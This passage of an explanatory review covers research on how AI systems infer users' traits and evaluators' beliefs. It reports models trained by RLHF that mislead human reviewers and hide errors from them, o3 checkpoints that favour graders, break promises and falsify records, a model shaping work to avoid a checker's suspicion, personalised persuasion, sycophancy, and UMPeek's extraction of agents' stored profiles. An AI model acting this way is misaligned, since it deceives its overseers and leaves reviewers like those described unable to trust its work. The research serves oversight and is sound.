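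They also trained a second set of probes, on the activations at the end of the user's own message, and used them to change the chatbot's answers. Adding a multiple of a probe's weights to the activations pushes the model toward answering as if the user were, say, rich or poor. GPT-4 compared pairs of answers and matched each answer to the right kind of user for 93% to 100% of the questions. Asked about travel to Hawaii, the chatbot at first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After a push toward low socioeconomic status, it said there were no direct flights.

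Chen and colleagues combined the two abilities in a dashboard next to the chat window. It shows the model's estimates of the user's attributes as percentages and lets the user change them. Nineteen people tried it. One set the socioeconomic status to low and got an eight-day itinerary for a ten-day trip to the Maldives. Most participants wanted to see and correct the estimates, though some found them uncomfortable.

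After six turns of conversation, the estimates of these people's age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average. A program that labeled everyone an adult woman with a college degree would have been right at least 82% of the time, because all 19 had college degrees, 17 were between 18 and 34, and 11 were women.

### What the wording gives away

The scores on invented conversations have a similar problem. In *How High Is 0.6?*, a reanalysis of several well-known probes, Garg (2026) trained a classifier on only the words and short letter sequences in Chen and colleagues' conversations. The table compares its accuracy with that of the original probes.

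| Attribute | Most common answer | Wording of the user's messages | Wording of the whole conversation | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Gender | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Education | 0.33 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.33 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 |

The classifier uses no language model, yet it does about as well as the probes because the text is full of clues. GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat wrote the users' messages to reflect each attribute. Some of the clues are specific to the model that wrote them. When Garg trained the classifier on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested it on Llama-2-Chat's, accuracy fell to between 0.76 and 0.90.

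A probe can reveal something beyond the wording only by outscoring the classifier. For gender, the classifier is 0.08 short of a perfect score, and the probe beats it by 0.02, which is within the margin of error. Garg concludes that these scores neither establish nor rule out that the model represents the user's attributes. The model may well represent them, but testing this requires conversations in which the wording doesn't give them away.

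Other probes pass the same check. Researchers trained probes to tell true statements from false ones using statements that compare numbers, then tested them on statements about Spanish–English translations. The probes were right 97% of the time, while a classifier based on wording was right 49%, no better than chance.

Changing the activations can influence the chatbot's answers, and Garg's comparison does not affect the evidence for that. But this evidence does not establish that the chatbot had formed an estimate of the user before anyone changed its activations. Pushing them toward "poor" might work much like adding the word "budget" to the conversation.

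### Stereotypes and real conversations

A probe is more informative if researchers train it on one kind of text and test it on another. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) trained probes on opening messages in which users stated their age, gender, race or socioeconomic status, and on others in which they didn't. They then applied the probes to conversations in which a simulated user mentioned foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits that fit a stereotype.

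The probe classified the user as Asian in 98.8% of conversations with Google's Gemma 2 when the topics were stereotypically Asian, and in 7.4% when they were neutral. With Llama 3.1, the figures were 24.6% and zero. A classifier trained only on the words of the opening messages could not have connected miso soup with Asian users, so the link must have come from the models' own associations. Still, the activations might reflect the conversation's topic more than any conclusion about the person.

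Asking the models directly would not have revealed this, because they named the stereotyped group in no more than 2% of answers when users asked about their own race or another attribute. But after a conversation with stereotypically Asian topics, when the user asked for a story about a festival from their culture, Llama wrote one with Korean street food and K-pop. Stereotypes could also outweigh what users had said about themselves. In up to 38.6% of cases, the probe on Llama indicated a different gender from the one the user had stated.

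Ordinary conversations seem to reveal much less. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) used chatbot conversations with real people who had described themselves in a survey. They turned off extended reasoning in Kimi K2.6, a large open-weight model, and asked it to guess seven attributes of a person from a single conversation. For only two attributes, gender and English proficiency, it did better than always giving the most common answer. Probes on two smaller models usually beat simple baselines, but even when choosing between two equally common groups, their best macro F1 was only about 70 out of 100, compared with about 50 for guessing.

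These results are compatible with the profiling studies, in which models got eight or nine in ten basic facts right. Those studies used many posts by people who wrote a lot, and a single conversation contains far fewer clues.

The topic of a conversation also had more effect on the models' advice than the user's background did. Gemma 3's salary recommendations for two users differed by about $180 more if the users had discussed different topics, but by only $3 to $14 more if they belonged to different groups. An AI system could likewise treat Ruth and Petra differently just because they comment on different parts of the code, without having a model of either of them.

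All these probes tested for demographic facts. None tested whether a model represents what a user believes about a particular question, or what it represents about a grader.

### Working backward from an agent's choices

Some user models certainly exist, because engineers built them. An AI agent that works for one person over a long period often has a profile or summary of that person and uses it to make choices on their behalf. In *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) showed that outsiders can recover much of this information without access to the profile. The attacker could be a supplier who makes only ordinary requests of the agent.

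The UMPeek method starts from choices that a request left open. Suppose the attacker asks the agent to suggest a restaurant, without mentioning diet, and it suggests vegetarian ones. The profile may say that the user is vegetarian, but there could be other explanations. The attacker repeats the request to see whether the pattern holds, then changes the task, perhaps by asking the agent to arrange catering. Another vegetarian choice supports the guess, while a menu heavy in meat counts against it. If the attacker had asked for meat, the menu would not be evidence either way. UMPeek keeps a guess only if enough visible choices support it and no comparable choice contradicts it.

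With up to 16 follow-up requests, UMPeek recovered what the agents had stored with an F1 of 0.619, compared with 0.100 for the best earlier method. The choice of follow-ups mattered more than their number. On a smaller, balanced sample, UMPeek scored 0.651, but only 0.281 when it used about as many follow-ups from a fixed list. The agents' first responses alone revealed almost nothing.

Li and colleagues also tested commercial memory services from Google, Amazon and Mem0. With only three requests in total, UMPeek averaged 0.500, compared with 0.180 for the best alternative. The test covered only 20 stored facts per service, all about invented users.

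UMPeek recovers what an agent has stored about someone, and that information may be false. But any information it detects affects the agent's choices, whereas a probe may detect information in a model's activations that never affects what the model does.

The payroll company could adapt the method to check its own AI system. It could request explanations of the same changes for Ruth and for Petra, and see whether the ones for Ruth regularly leave out the tax library. If they leave it out across many different changes, but include it when the company withholds Ruth's records, the system is almost certainly using what it has inferred about her.

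## When training rewards what the evaluator believes

An AI system can produce work that suits Ruth's beliefs without stored information about her. If the payroll company trained the system on her verdicts, every change she approved would earn a reward, including changes with faults she had missed. The system would tend to produce more of whatever she approves. In experiments, this kind of training has made models' mistakes harder for people to catch. More recent work finds that models in training also reason about what will earn a high score, although the scorer is usually a program rather than a particular person.

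### A hand in front of a ball

Developers commonly train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF:

1. People rate a model's outputs, or choose the better of two.
2. Developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict these judgments.
3. The reward model scores many new outputs, and the training adjusts the original model so that it scores higher.

The people in step 1 can only judge what they believe the model did. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes a 2017 experiment in which an AI was trained to grasp a ball with a simulated robot hand. Evaluators watched videos of its attempts. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball but seemed to be holding it, so the evaluators gave positive feedback even though the AI hadn't grasped the ball.

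Training strengthens whatever behavior scores well, so the AI could influence the evaluators' verdicts without knowing that anyone was watching or inferring what they believed. Random errors by evaluators do limited harm, because they tend to cancel out over many examples. But if evaluators make the same error every time, the AI can learn to produce outputs that trigger it.

Ruth rejects changes with confusing error messages, but she approves changes with rounding faults because she trusts the tax library. Training on her verdicts would improve the error messages without fixing the rounding faults.

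### The human simulator

A natural remedy is to ask the AI whether the hand is holding the ball, since the AI may have information that the video lacks. The Alignment Research Center, a research nonprofit, explained why this is difficult in a 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge, which is information that a model has but does not report.

Suppose developers train the AI to answer the question, using the evaluators' answers as labels. The AI could learn to be a "direct translator", which reports what its own information indicates about the ball, or a "human simulator", which works out and reports what a person watching the video would conclude.

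| What happens | Evaluators' label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hand holds the ball | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The hand clearly misses | No | No | No |
| The hand is in front of the ball and seems to hold it | Yes | No | Yes |

The human simulator matches all three labels, while the direct translator loses a point for a correct answer. If developers threw out every example in which the evaluators might be mistaken, both methods would get perfect scores, and the labels would not determine which one the AI learned. It would be hard to find out afterwards, because the methods give different answers only when people are wrong about the facts.

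A human simulator would pass the false-belief test about Jill and her toy, but it would give Jill's answer even to someone who asked where the toy really is.

This argument is theoretical and does not show that any trained model works this way. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes getting a model to reveal its latent knowledge as an unsolved problem.

### Evaluators who did worse after training

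*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tests whether ordinary RLHF makes people worse at judging a model's work. It compares two small language models before and after training.

Wen and colleagues trained two versions of a model that answered questions about long passages by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. They trained one version with a reward model that imitated people's judgments of such arguments, and the other with a reward model built from people's general preferences between chatbot answers.

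The other model wrote programs. There were too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model, so the researchers rewarded this model for programs that passed two simple tests. They chose this reward because a pilot study had shown that people often check programs with a few simple tests. The reward agreed with people's verdicts almost as well as people agreed with each other (a correlation of 0.59, compared with 0.63).

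Evaluators then judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which. For the questions, 35 people experienced in such work had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. For the programs, 10 students who knew the programming language had ten minutes each and could run the code. They earned more for correct judgments. The researchers could check the verdicts against answers from people who had no time limit, and against a much larger set of tests for each program.

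| Task and reward | Wrong outputs approved, before | After | Evaluators' error rate, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Questions, general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The models barely improved at the tasks, but evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of their outputs. In the first row, the evaluators ended up wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than choosing between the two answers at random.

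The evaluators used all three minutes on the questions both before and after training, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so lack of effort does not explain the result. Between 71% and 90% of them got worse, depending on the task and reward, so a few gullible people did not cause it either. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for actually being correct, the models got better at the tasks and misled people far less often. The problem was therefore what the reward measured, not reinforcement learning itself.

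After the ordinary training, the question-answering model defended wrong answers more consistently and with more convincing evidence, some of it invented. The programming model's faulty programs became harder to read. Neither model had encountered the people who judged it, so both had learned to exploit weaknesses that many people share. A system trained this way would not be especially good at misleading Ruth, but it might get the same fault past her, Imran and Petra.

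The experiment's measurements are now mainly of historical interest because the models were tiny by current standards. The evaluators also worked under tight time limits and only had to say whether each output was correct. Reviewers who had more time, or who had to explain their verdicts, might have done better.

An earlier probe was nearly perfect at detecting bad code from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write it (AUROC 0.993), but a similar probe did little better than guessing on programs from Wen and colleagues' model. A method that catches deliberately planted deception may therefore miss misleading work that emerges from ordinary training.

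Other evidence suggests that the problem extends beyond these two tasks. Lang and Forré describe a 2024 experiment in which a language model misled a simulated evaluator into believing that it had completed a checklist. Lang and colleagues also point to OpenAI's system card, or published testing report, for o1, a model from later that year. According to the card, o1 sometimes knowingly gave incorrect information or left out something important.

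### Judging from part of the picture

The evaluators in Wen and colleagues' study could see the whole answer or program but had little time to check it. Reviewers of AI agents often cannot see everything the agent did, no matter how much time they have. Lang and colleagues analyzed what RLHF does when evaluators have only this partial view.

Let s be what happened, o what the evaluator sees and G(s) the true value of what happened. B(s | o) is the probability that the evaluator gives to s after seeing o. The evaluator's rating is the expected value under those beliefs:

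rating(o) = sum over s of B(s | o) × G(s)

Suppose the payroll company's AI system installs an update, which is worth 10 points if it works and 0 if it fails. Ruth sees only a log. When the log shows no error, she thinks there is a 90% chance that the update worked, so her rating is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0, or 9. After a successful update, the system can write a long report that removes all her doubt, but it loses half a point for the time this takes.

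| What the system does | True value | Ruth's rating |
|---|---|---|
| The update works, with an ordinary log | 10 | 9 |
| The update works, with a long report | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| The update fails, and the log shows the error | 0 | 0 |
| The update fails, and the log shows no error | 0 | 9 |

Training on these ratings rewards the system for leaving errors out of the log. Lang and colleagues call this "deceptive inflation", meaning that the evaluator overestimates the work more than she would if the system behaved as well as possible. The training also rewards the long report, although the ordinary log is worth more. Lang and colleagues call this "overjustification", because the system gives up real value to stop the evaluator from underestimating its work. Neither definition requires an intention to deceive.

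Lang and colleagues assumed that feedback is unlimited and that what happened fully determines what the evaluator sees. They proved that, under these assumptions, if the behavior RLHF favors is not truly the best available, it must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

The problem would disappear if Ruth knew exactly how the system behaves and reasoned perfectly. She would know how often a clean log follows a failed update, and her ratings would be right on average. Lang and colleagues consider these assumptions unrealistic. If Ruth only learned to distrust clean logs, she would lower the reward for hiding errors, but she would also underrate successful updates and so increase the incentive to write long reports.

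### Crediting what the evaluator thought she saw

Belief inference can also help overseers. If developers knew what an evaluator believed the AI had done, they could apply her rating to that behavior instead of to what the AI actually did. Lang and Forré worked out when this would reveal what she values.

In the model, an evaluator cares about certain features of the AI's behavior. The behavior's true value is the sum of the features present, each weighted by how much she cares about it. Her rating uses the same weights but applies them to the features she believes are present.

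Suppose two features matter in the robot-hand case: whether the hand reaches the ball and whether it grasps it. The evaluator gives one video 10 points because she thinks the hand has done both, when it has only reached the ball. She gives another video 2 points because the camera angle makes it obvious that the hand has only reached the ball.

| Video | Features present | Features she believes are present | Rating | True value |
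|---|---|---|---|---|
| The hand seems to grasp the ball | Reach | Reach and grasp | 10 | 2 |
| The hand clearly does not grasp it | Reach | Reach | 2 | 2 |
| A real grasp that she has not rated | Reach and grasp | Unknown | None | 10 |

Ordinary RLHF would treat the behavior in the top row as worth 10 points. Developers who know her beliefs can instead solve for the value of reaching (r) and the value of grasping (g). Her ratings give r + g = 10 and r = 2, so g = 8. The misleading video therefore deserved only 2 points, and reaching followed by a real grasp deserves 10.

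This works only because her beliefs differed between the videos. If she had thought the hand grasped the ball every time, the developers would know only that r + g = 10. Reaching might then be worth 2 points or 10, and if it were worth 10, stopping in front of the ball would be as good as grasping it.

Each behavior can be described by a list of features. In the example, the list has one number for reaching and one for grasping, so (1, 0) means that the hand reached the ball without grasping it. In general, developers can recover the evaluator's true values if they can build the list for every possible behavior by adding and subtracting multiples of the lists she believed she saw. If they know nothing in advance about her values, this condition is also necessary. But if they already knew, for example, that she gives no credit for reaching alone, r + g = 10 would be enough to show that g =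 10.

The evaluator therefore has to notice each important feature at least some of the time, though not every time. Lang and Forré give the example of code with a security vulnerability. If the evaluator never notices vulnerabilities, the developers can't learn from her ratings how much she minds them, and training could even reward them. If she notices one in another piece of code, the developers can recover her true values, even though she still misses the one in the original code.

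Similarly, Ruth's approvals alone are compatible with her not caring about correct rounding. If she rejected one change because she noticed a rounding fault, that could show how much she cares, provided the developers also knew what she believed about the other changes.

That condition is demanding because developers must know what the evaluator believes before they can infer what she wants, just as inferring a person's beliefs from choices required knowing what that person wanted. Developers who know neither face the identification problem again.

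Lang and Forré suggest a way to approximate the evaluator's beliefs with language models, though they have not tested it:

1. Run a capable model on the full record of what the AI did, and use its activations to represent the features present.
2. Run a version of the model with the evaluator's limitations on what she saw, and use its activations to represent the features she believes are present.
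3. Find the weights that best predict her ratings from the activations in step 2.
4. Apply those weights to the activations in step 1 to score what really happened.

For step 2, developers might tell the model to think like a typical evaluator, or use an earlier, less capable version of the model. They would not need to list the evaluator's features exactly, because a richer set would be enough if it could reproduce her values and ratings without ambiguity.

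Lang and Forré call step 2 the most speculative part. The digital twins that avoided common human errors are a reason to doubt it, because a model that detects a fault may represent Ruth as noticing it too. Developers could use a good model of her beliefs to correct her ratings, but it would be dangerous if the system under review used it to find out what she will miss.

### Models that reason about their graders

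The robot hand shows that training can produce behavior that exploits evaluators' mistakes even when the AI has no representation of an evaluator. Language models can also reason explicitly about the grader, the person or program that scores their output.

*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, published in March 2026, reports a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for deceptive behavior. The study uses "metagaming" to mean a model's reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the scenario in its task. For example, a model given a programming problem might reason about whether somebody will run further tests on its answer.

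The researchers examined the written reasoning of o3, an OpenAI model, at several points in its training, focusing on a stage that developed its capabilities before any safety training. During this stage, metagaming increased both in tests of ability and in tests of whether the model behaves as its developers intend. In the tests of behavior, the share of runs in which o3 recognized that kind of test rose from 2% to 20.6%. Metagaming also rose on a task where the length of the reasoning hardly changed, so longer reasoning does not explain the trend.

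Later training had mixed effects. The table compares the end of the capabilities stage with the released version of o3.

| Test | Metagaming, end of capabilities stage | Metagaming, released o3 |
|---|---|---|
| An impossible programming task | 62.1% | 58.3% |
| A quiz in which a high score has unwelcome consequences for the model | 23.5% | 54.5% |
| A temptation to falsify records | 54.9% | 2.7% |

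The rate of misbehavior on the records test also fell, from 95.2% to 0.7%. The researchers could not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or had stopped writing down its reasoning about oversight.

Metagaming in written reasoning seems rare in ordinary use. Reviewers confirmed it in about 0.01% of a sample of OpenAI's internal coding conversations and about 0.03% of a sample of ChatGPT's responses. The researchers state that metagaming is not harmful in itself. A model can be mistaken about what the grader wants, or reason about oversight and then behave well. The researchers are concerned because good behavior that depends on expecting a check may stop when the model expects none.

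Written reasoning may miss much of this. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, summarize evidence from Anthropic's system cards for three of its models:

- For Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor that reads activations found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of the training episodes it sampled, including cases where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading.
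- For Claude Fable 5, unwritten reasoning about graders increased during training. When researchers adjusted the activations to suppress the model's representation of the grader, its behavior changed and it earned less reward.
- For Claude Mythos Preview, the card describes a case in which the model shaped a submission around what a person checking it might find suspicious.

The Fable result is stronger evidence than the 5% figure because it suggests that the model used the information rather than merely representing it. The Mythos case comes closest to reasoning about an overseer's beliefs, although the overseer was hypothetical.

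Being aware of a grader is different from trying to please it. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) caution that Anthropic's results demonstrate awareness but do not directly measure whether a model prioritizes pleasing the grader.

### Two copies and a broken promise

Højmark and colleagues call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behavior depends on what it believes the grader rewards. To measure this, they changed what models had learned about the grader and observed whether the models' behavior changed too.

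Researchers trained copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, that presented a claim about the grader as true. The documents described what the grader rewards but never showed an AI acting on it, so the model had no example to imitate. The researchers used training instead of putting the claim in the prompt, which would have been easier, because a model might disbelieve a prompt or recognize that it was being tested.

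A single claim would not have been enough. If a model learns that the grader likes double quotation marks in code, it may assume that users like them too and switch in order to help them. The researchers therefore set the grader against another party. One copy learned that the grader prefers double quotation marks and users prefer single ones, and another copy learned the reverse. The measure is the difference between the two copies:

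grader gap = rate of double quotes when the grader prefers them − rate when users prefer them

If 70% of one copy's programs use double quotes and 20% of the other's do, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favor. A model that follows users would have a negative gap.

The researchers checked the method on models that had been trained to please a known party. It usually identified that party, though models trained to please users sometimes appeared to favor the grader. The researchers also tested a version of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, that had learned to cheat on programming tests when another group trained it. On one choice of coding style, the average grader gap was 86 points for this version and 33 for the original.

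They then applied the method to four checkpoints (saved copies) from the capabilities stage of o3's training. Across 14 coding tests, the average gap in favor of the grader grew as training went on. When the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the gap changed much less.

One test measured honesty. The model must promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but it cannot finish its programming task without it. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other had learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise in about 300 runs.

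| Checkpoint | Taught that the grader rewards finishing the task | Taught that the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The 87% is close to the late checkpoint's rate before it saw the documents. The late checkpoint therefore seems to have behaved from the start as if finishing the task was what counted, and learning that the grader rewards honesty changed its behavior. A second test, about falsifying reports, also showed a small gap for the early checkpoint and a large one for the late one.

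These checkpoints came from a single training run and had received no safety training, so the rates do not describe the o3 that the public used. Most of the tasks were short. The researchers had to adjust the documents repeatedly to get reliable results, so a small gap in another model could mean only that the documents failed to teach it the claim. Training on the documents might also have changed the models in unintended ways. But the experiment provides causal evidence that what a model has learned about its grader can determine whether it keeps a promise.

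### Is it just reading the question?

Critics of the idea of metagaming argue that much of this reasoning is ordinary task interpretation. A model has only the text in front of it, so to answer well it has to work out who would write such a text and what they would consider a good answer. A student does the same when they notice that a question is worth ten points and write more than one line.

The definition also depends on where the scenario ends and the outside world begins, which the text often doesn't make clear. Two people may send the same request for a rounding function, one expecting the model to think about the tests the function must pass and the other considering those tests outside the task. In one of OpenAI's examples, the task was to decide whether a piece of text was part of how developers oversee the model, which would be hard to do without thinking about oversight.

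A model can learn habits from a grader without reasoning about the grader. If a grader rewarded certain stock phrases, the model may keep using them even with a user who has said they are annoying. A model that adapted its behavior to win each user's approval would drop them. Such a habit could still mislead Ruth, but the model would behave the same way with everyone.

The critics have a strong case against treating every mention of a grader as a sign of bad motives, and OpenAI concedes part of it by stating that metagaming is not harmful in itself. Their argument is weaker against the belief-editing experiment, where the documents gave the grader and OpenAI's leadership explicit, opposing preferences. Trying to understand what the developer wanted would not lead a model to follow the grader's preference instead. In another example from Højmark and colleagues, a user asked a late o3 checkpoint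 for an odd number, but stray text in the prompt indicated that a grader rewarded even ones, and the checkpoint answered 4. The researchers picked this example for its clarity, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

People who use current models for everyday work disagree about how often they see similar behavior. This may be because models behave differently when a task resembles the scored exercises in their training, with a clear goal and an obvious way to check the result. If so, a review tool that shows the AI system its approval rate might encourage the behavior that reviewers are supposed to catch.

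### Most of these graders are not people

The largest gap in this evidence is that hardly any of the graders are particular people. Højmark and colleagues define the grader as an automated process, and in their experiment it was a fictional program for scoring code. Wen and colleagues used real people as evaluators, but the models had trained on simple tests or on judgments pooled from many other people. None of these experiments tested whether a model given one reviewer's records would infer that reviewer's beliefs and adapt its work to them.

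The belief-editing experiment also gave the late o3 checkpoint thousands of documents about the grader, and the checkpoint acted on what it learned from them. A system at the payroll company would have to infer from comments and logs that Ruth trusts the tax library, and models have been poor at inferring such specific opinions. The system would also get less practice. An automated grader can score a model's work millions of times under the same rules, while Ruth gives a few verdicts a day and may change her mind.

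These difficulties may not protect Ruth for long. A model that already tries to satisfy its grader would only need to learn that she now has that role, and its obvious next step would be to infer what she approves from her past verdicts. Researchers could test this by adapting the two-copy method. One copy would learn that Ruth checks rounding and Imran does not, and the other would learn the reverse. If each copy made more rounding faults in work sent to the reviewer it had learned doesn't check rounding, it would be acting on beliefs about a particular person. This test would not show whether a model could also change that person's mind through flattery or personalized arguments.

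## Whether knowing a person's beliefs makes them easier to sway

A system can exploit Ruth's trust in the tax library without changing her opinions, but swaying her requires persuasion. In experiments, AI systems are often good at changing people's minds, but giving the systems personal information about those people has usually added little. The information seems to help more when it is the particular belief that a person's opinion rests on.

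### What the 81% figure compares

The best-known experiment is reported in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), in which 900 people debated questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each person spent about ten minutes debating either another participant or GPT-4 and rated their agreement with the proposition before and after. Some opponents received the person's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The researchers told GPT-4 to use these facts to make its arguments more convincing.

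The table shows how each kind of opponent changed the odds that a person would come to agree more with the other side, compared with a human opponent without personal information about that person.

| Opponent | Change in odds | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Human with personal information | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |
| GPT-4 without personal information | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
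| GPT-4 with personal information | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |

The 81.2% combines the effect of replacing a person with GPT-4 and the effect of giving GPT-4 the information. Dividing the odds for GPT-4 with the information by the odds for GPT-4 without it isolates the second effect. The result is 1.812 / 1.219, or about 1.487, a gain of 48.7%. The confidence interval for that gain runs from −2.9% to +127.6%, so the information may have helped a great deal or not at all.

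The original article reported this difference as statistically significant, but Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) withdrew that claim in *Author Correction* because of a calculation error. The 81.2% is also easy to misread as the gain over a persuader without personal data, as *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) does.

### Half a percentage point

A much larger study from 2025 gives a far more precise estimate. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 language models. People rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after. The researchers tried three ways of personalizing the conversation:

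- They put the person's initial rating, and the person's own explanation of it, into the model's prompt.
- They trained models on conversations that came with this information and nine demographic and political facts.
- They trained a reward model to use all of this information to pick the reply most likely to persuade that person.

Without personalization, the conversations moved people by 8.5 points compared with a control group. Personalization added 0.43 points on average (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no personalization method added more than one point in any experiment. Telling a model to focus on facts and evidence added 2.29 points over a basic instruction to be persuasive. The instruction to focus on facts also made some models less accurate. One version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time when following it, compared with 78% under other instructions.

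*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) compared generic and tailored messages from GPT-4 in two experiments, one about immigration (1,862 people) and the other about teachers' political views in the classroom (1,819 people). The messages generally moved attitudes by 2.5 to 4 percentage points, and the tailored ones did not do clearly better. The experiments could reliably detect only differences larger than about 1.5 points, so they would probably have missed a gain of 0.43 points.

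### Why the estimates differ

The disagreement comes partly from comparing different things, as with the 81.2% figure, and partly from small samples. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) suggests that how each study used personal information may also matter. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, argues that researchers should ask which kinds of personalization help and by how much, rather than whether personalization works in general.

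Tailoring can help only to the extent that different arguments work on different people. Suppose argument A moves half of a group by 10 points and the other half by 8, while argument B does the reverse. Sending everyone argument A moves people by 9 points on average, and matching each person to the better argument raises that to 10. If the weaker argument had no effect, matching would double the average from 5 to 10. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the small gain they found from tailoring fits theories in which people respond to arguments in much the same way.

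Conversation may also narrow the gap. A person who objects that a policy costs too much reveals which concern to address, even to a model that started with no profile. The "unpersonalized" models in these experiments may therefore have picked up much of the relevant information within a few turns.

Studies also measure different outcomes. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) found that messages matched to people's psychological profiles had more influence than unmatched ones, across four studies with 1,788 people. According to *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), the outcomes included people's willingness to pay or donate and how persuasive they found a message, though people can rate a message as persuasive without changing their minds.

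### The belief behind the opinion

Most of these profiles consisted largely of demographic facts, which reveal little about why a particular person holds an opinion. *When Information Affects Attitudes* (2025) comes closer to testing whether knowing a person's beliefs makes them easier to persuade. A language model asked people about an opinion they held strongly and the "focal belief" they described as central to it. The researchers then randomly assigned each person a factual argument against that belief, an argument against a relevant belief the person had not mentioned, or a placebo.

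Both kinds of argument weakened the belief they addressed, and the effects lasted at least a week. But arguments against the focal belief changed the underlying opinion more, and for longer. For example, if Ruth trusts the tax library because the tax authority tests it, an argument about those tests should affect her trust more than one about how many companies use the library.

This is the best evidence here that knowing a belief helps a persuader. But the participants stated the focal beliefs themselves, and a system that has to infer them will often be wrong.

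Wrong guesses about a person can make an appeal less effective. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) showed people short appeals from cancer charities and let them donate part of a ten-cent bonus. Some appeals matched the reader's age group, gender, politics and religiosity, some were generic, and some matched a different kind of person. The researchers reported that appeals written for the wrong profile did worse in one experiment (658 people) and that appeals written for the right profile did better in the other (642 people).

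Let G be the gain from a correct guess, L the loss from a wrong one and p the chance of being correct. Tailoring then pays on average only if:

p × G > (1 − p) × L

At p = 0.28, about the accuracy of the best stance predictions for Hacker News users, the gain from a correct guess would have to be more than about 2.6 times the loss from a wrong one for tailoring to help on average. A system that tailored its explanations to weak guesses about Ruth could do worse than one that sent everybody the same explanation. It could avoid some of this loss by tailoring only when it was confident.

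### Heart rate and pupil size

A small experiment tested the use of information that people had not chosen to give. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) had 24 people wear a virtual reality headset and hold four conversations each with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against their opinions. In half of the conversations, the model received measures of how much the person's heart rate and pupil size had varied during each turn. During the first two conversations, participants did not know that the model could receive these measures.

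When the chatbot had the data, people moved at least one point on a seven-point scale toward its position in 25 of 47 conversations (53%), compared with 12 of 46 (26%) when it didn't. On average, they moved 0.57 points further when the chatbot had the data.

When the researchers removed the data, they also removed instructions to infer the person's state and choose a suitable tone, so the data may not explain the whole difference. In a preliminary test, judges recognized emotional adaptation in 99.6% of judgments when the model had both, 15.1% when it had only the instructions and 2.8% when it had only the data. The data clearly changed the replies, but the main experiment did not test the instructions alone. The chatbot also asked fewer questions when it had the data, and this more assertive style might have been persuasive regardless of the person's heart activity.

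Even if the data caused the entire gain, heart rate and pupil size indicate something about arousal or effort, not what a person believes. An AI system might use them to decide when to press Ruth, but it would not learn from them that she trusts the tax library.

### Agreeing with what someone has said

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with views that a user has revealed. Suppose Ruth writes, "I assume the tax library handles the rounding," and the AI system agrees, although it has found a fault. The system doesn't need to infer her belief, because she stated it. If she had said nothing, and the system left rounding out of its explanation because her old comments suggested that she trusts the library, it would be acting on an inferred belief.

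The company could tell these apart by comparing explanations of the same code with and without Ruth's records, as long as it also varied whether she states her view.

The evidence on sycophancy mostly concerns stated views. In a benchmark described by Akbulut and colleagues, Cheng and colleagues compared advice from several language models with advice from people recruited online, and found that the models' advice was more sycophantic. In later experiments by Cheng and colleagues, sycophantic advice made people less willing to act considerately in conflicts with others. These users were asking about their own relationships, and a chatbot given only one side of a quarrel can please the user by taking that side.

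A model can also adapt to someone's outlook without endorsing any particular claim. *Playing with the dials of belief* discusses "perspective mimesis", Jain and colleagues' term for a chatbot adopting the user's way of interpreting things. Ruth's comments are mostly about error messages. If an AI system came to describe every change to her in terms of error messages, it would never prompt her to think about rounding, even if it said nothing false about it.

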